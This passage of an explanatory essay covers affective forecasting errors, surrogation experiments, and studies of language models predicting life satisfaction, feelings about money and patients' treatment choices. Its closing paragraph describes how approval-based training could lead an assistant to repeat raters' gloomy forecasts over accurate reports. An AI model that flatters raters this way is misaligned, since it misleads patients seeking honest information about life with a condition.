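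An adviser who knows the usual size of an error can instead correct the forecast afterwards. Odermatt and Stutzer treated a forecast as a mixture of present and future satisfaction, with α as the weight on the present. Rearranging their formula gives

future = (forecast − α × present) / (1 − α).

For widowhood, α was about 0.5. Suppose a new widow's satisfaction has fallen three points and she expects to be 1.5 points below her old level in five years. The corrected forecast is (−1.5 + 0.5 × 3) / 0.5 = 0, a full recovery. If she had expected to be two points below, the corrected forecast would be −1. A half-point change in her answer changes the result by a whole point, so the correction works better for averages than for individuals. It also requires a value of α for the event, and researchers have values for only a few events.

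### Using someone else's report

François de La Rochefoucauld advised people in the 17th century to find out how happy others are with a thing they own before setting their hearts on it. Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, reproduces the abstract and conclusions of a paper in which Gilbert's group tested this idea. The psychologists call it surrogation, because another person's reaction replaces one's own imagining.

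The first experiment used five-minute speed dates. Time reports that 33 undergraduate women took part, while the abstract gives 25, perhaps because some women only supplied ratings. Before meeting a man, each woman saw either his photograph and a short profile or another woman's enjoyment rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. The woman about to meet him then predicted how much she would enjoy the date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, seeing the other woman's rating halved the average error in these predictions.

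In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Those who knew only how another student had felt after being evaluated predicted more accurately than those who had seen the evaluation itself. Yet large majorities of both the participants and independent judges thought that seeing the evaluation would help more, and the participants still thought so after it had led to less accurate predictions.

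Gilbert's group points out that surrogation works better the more alike people's reactions are and the less accurately they imagine them. In a simple model, let *σ* be the standard deviation of feelings among people in a condition, *b* the average error of outsiders' forecasts and *s* the spread of those errors around their average. If someone forecasts her own feelings, her average squared error is *b*² + *s*². If she copies the report of one insider chosen at random, the error is 2*σ*², because her reaction and the insider's both vary. Copying the average of *n* insiders gives *σ*² × (1 + 1/*n*).

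For mood on dialysis, *b* was 1.08 points. Even if every outsider made the same error (*s* = 0), one patient's report would predict better than an outsider's forecast as long as *σ* was below 0.76. The Michigan study could reliably detect a difference of 0.23 between groups of 49, which suggests that *σ* was roughly half a point. At that value, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 0.71 with one patient's report, 0.52 with the average of ten reports, and at least 1.08 with an outsider's own forecast.

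The result is different for a widow's life satisfaction. In the German panel, *σ* was about 1.75 points, so one other widow's answer would typically be off by about 2.5 points. The average of many would still typically be off by 1.75 points, because some people are always more satisfied than others. The newly widowed underestimated their future satisfaction by only 0.63 points on average, and a widow's own forecast also contains information about herself. A good adviser would start from how satisfied she was before the death and add the average change among earlier widows, which was close to zero after five years.

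The choice of insider matters too. A patient in her first week on dialysis can describe that week, but someone deciding about the next ten years needs to hear from long-term dialysis patients. Someone considering a transplant should ask people who have had one, because patients still on dialysis tend to overestimate its benefits.

Outsiders do use information about a person's satisfaction when they value health. Dolan and colleagues asked respondents to choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. Respondents chose the longer life more often when the description said that the person was highly satisfied with life or health. They chose the shorter one more often when it said that satisfaction with health was low, except in cases of extreme pain, perhaps because they already assumed that such a person would be dissatisfied. The respondents' own life satisfaction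 generally made no difference. The satisfaction levels in the descriptions were invented, so an adviser who passed on inflated reports would change valuations just as effectively.

### How well do language models predict life satisfaction?

A language model can draw on the written experience of far more people than a doctor meets, including people who have been ill or poor. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use this material to predict life satisfaction accurately. They used World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. Each prompt listed one person's characteristics, such as age, income, health, employment and perceived freedom, and asked how satisfied that person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3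 27B.

The researchers compared these predictions with those of a linear regression that used the same kinds of information. The regression's average error was 1.37 points, while the four language models' errors ranged from 1.57 points, for GPT-4o mini and Llama, to 1.80 for Gemma. The regression had an advantage, since the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey and tested it on the rest, whereas the language models had no training for this task. Even with that advantage, its error shows how much a list of circumstances leaves out. No people made forecasts in this study, so we can't tell from it whether the models would predict better than a human adviser.

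All the methods, including regression, did worst with people who reported low satisfaction, who are often the people an adviser would want to identify. The problem was especially severe in the language models.

The models also weighted people's circumstances differently from the survey data:

- Poor health and unemployment went with lower satisfaction in the survey, but the models predicted even larger losses.
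- The models understated how much satisfaction rose with income and perceived freedom.
- Three of the four models, all except Claude, predicted a strong benefit from education. In the survey the benefit was modest once the researchers allowed for things like income and marital status.

The error about health resembles the focusing illusion. A model may reproduce the emphasis in what people write, although it has no attention to misdirect as a person does. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest this for unemployment, whose psychological harm features prominently in Western accounts. The error about income is in the opposite direction from that of the Americans who exaggerated the unhappiness of people on low incomes.

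This difference is largest where people are poorest. Satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries than in richer ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same slope in both. They also overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya. After adjusting for individual circumstances, countries' average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 point above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. A charity that relied on the models would underestimate both how dissatisfied poor people in these countries are and how strongly their satisfaction is associated with income.

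Two experiments tested where the errors come from and whether information can correct them. In one, the models read fabricated research papers that linked absurd experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur as a companion, to higher or lower life satisfaction. They then predicted the life satisfaction of people with similar experiences that the papers had not mentioned, such as hearing messages from mythical beings. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually as the wording moved from one experience to the other, while Claude's changed little. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this as reliance on similar wording instead of understanding. But a sensible person who believed the paper about unicorns might also expect other mythical voices to be good for people, so the experiment does not clearly distinguish reliance on wording from understanding.

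In the other experiment, the researchers told Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most of the world. Claude had previously predicted that satisfaction in the four African countries would be as high as in the United States, or higher. Afterwards, its predictions for all four were lower than for the United States and closer to the survey results, though a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin American and other countries also changed, although the researchers had not mentioned them. Correcting forecasts for one group can therefore change forecasts for others, so developers would need to check those groups too.

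These four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the errors may now be smaller. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested ten models, including several later ones such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. They asked them how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When a prompt contained only one outcome, most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at maximum happiness but large losses at only about half of maximum unhappiness. People in a comparable experiment had rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

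The researchers then had two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the outcomes in one prompt. The ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money, and the stronger response to gains disappeared or reversed. People's valuations of illness also depend on whether they judge conditions one at a time or side by side. An adviser built on such a model could therefore forecast the same event differently depending on what else was in the prompt.

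The money experiment is only indirect evidence about advice. The models, like human participants, rated how the outcomes would feel to them, not to a user, and the test did not involve lasting conditions such as illness or poverty. Marks and Vollberg do not claim that the models feel anything. They found that a model's ratings did not reliably explain its choices between gambles better than the amounts of money did, so a developer can't assume that a model's accurate forecasts of feelings would shape its recommendations.

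### Predicting a patient's choices

Choosing for someone else is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a patient is unconscious. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on a simpler version of the task. They created 50 synthetic patients from the survey answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, each a choice between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

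GPT-4 correctly predicted which of two treatments a synthetic patient would choose 70.5% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. Its accuracy was 53% with five example answers and 64% with ten, and further examples helped less. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. Cheng and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of surrogate decision makers, who are usually relatives choosing on a patient's behalf, but that is a modest standard. The sample is also small, and synthetic patients may be more consistent than real ones.

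A prediction about a patient who cannot communicate can be correct and still contain a forecasting error. A healthy man might say he would refuse treatment rather than live with paralysis, and then have a stroke that paralyses him and leaves him unable to communicate. A system trained on his earlier choices could correctly predict that he would refuse. But he made those choices as an outsider, and may have expected far more misery than he would feel. A system trained on data from paralysed people might better predict what he would say after a year of adaptation. The hospital would have to decide which prediction to use, and improving the accuracy of either would not settle that question.

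The same distinction applies to predictions of satisfaction. Pataranutaporn and colleagues scored models by how closely they matched survey answers, so a model with no error would also reproduce any mistakes in those answers. In the hypothetical example of disabled people who report a satisfaction of 7 when their true satisfaction is 6, that model would answer 7. This correctly predicts their reports, but we would need further argument to treat 7 as the right measure of how they are doing, or of how much a cure would be worth to them, since people can value things that make little difference to their satisfaction.

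### What would a value learner inherit?

A value learner is an artificial system that works out what people value from their choices, ratings or writing, instead of following values a programmer specified. What it learns about an illness depends on whose evidence it uses and what that evidence measures. The table shows the value a learner would give a year on dialysis, based on different data, and the errors it could pick up.

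| Training data | Value of a year on dialysis | Errors it could inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' valuations, 1978 | 0.39 | Excessive expectations of misery |
| Insiders' valuations, 1978 | 0.56 | Forgetting full health, or expecting too much of it |
| Both, unlabelled, with nine outsiders to each insider | 0.41 | Mostly the outsiders' errors |
| Insiders' mood divided by healthy people's mood | 0.84 | Ignoring everything except mood |

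The third row assumes that the learner settles on a weighted average, 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.41. For most serious conditions, outsiders greatly outnumber insiders, so adding a few patients' answers to a large mixed dataset would hardly change the result. The figure in the last row assumes that a neutral mood is no better than being dead, and a different assumption would change it.

Language models learn from text, where descriptions of the early period of a condition are harder to separate from descriptions of later life with it. Someone writing about blindness for a sighted audience may dwell on losing one's sight, and Brazier and colleagues suspect that the public does the same when valuing blindness in surveys. A model trained mostly on such text could learn a reasonable picture of the first months and wrongly apply it to the decades that follow. Text by people with a condition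 has different gaps, because those who have died of it, or are too ill or disabled to write, contribute little.

Labeled training data would help an artificial adviser. If the data recorded who was speaking, how long they had lived with the condition and whether they had since recovered, a system could estimate separately what healthy people expect, what new patients expect and what long-term patients report. Surveys that follow the same people would be even more useful, because the system could learn the size of the forecasting error by comparing their predictions with their later reports. An assistant could then tell a newly diagnosed patient how people with her condition usually feel after five years, and how far that differs from what they first expected. If she asked what life with the condition is worth, it would still need a rule for weighing the three groups' answers.

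Training on users' approval could undo some of this. Developers commonly adjust chat assistants to give the answers people prefer, and most people who rate an answer about paralysis have presumably never been paralysed. Gilbert's participants trusted their own picture of an event over another person's report, even after that picture had misled them. If raters do the same, they may give an accurate answer a low rating because it seems too cheerful, and the assistant would learn to repeat the outsiders' forecast.
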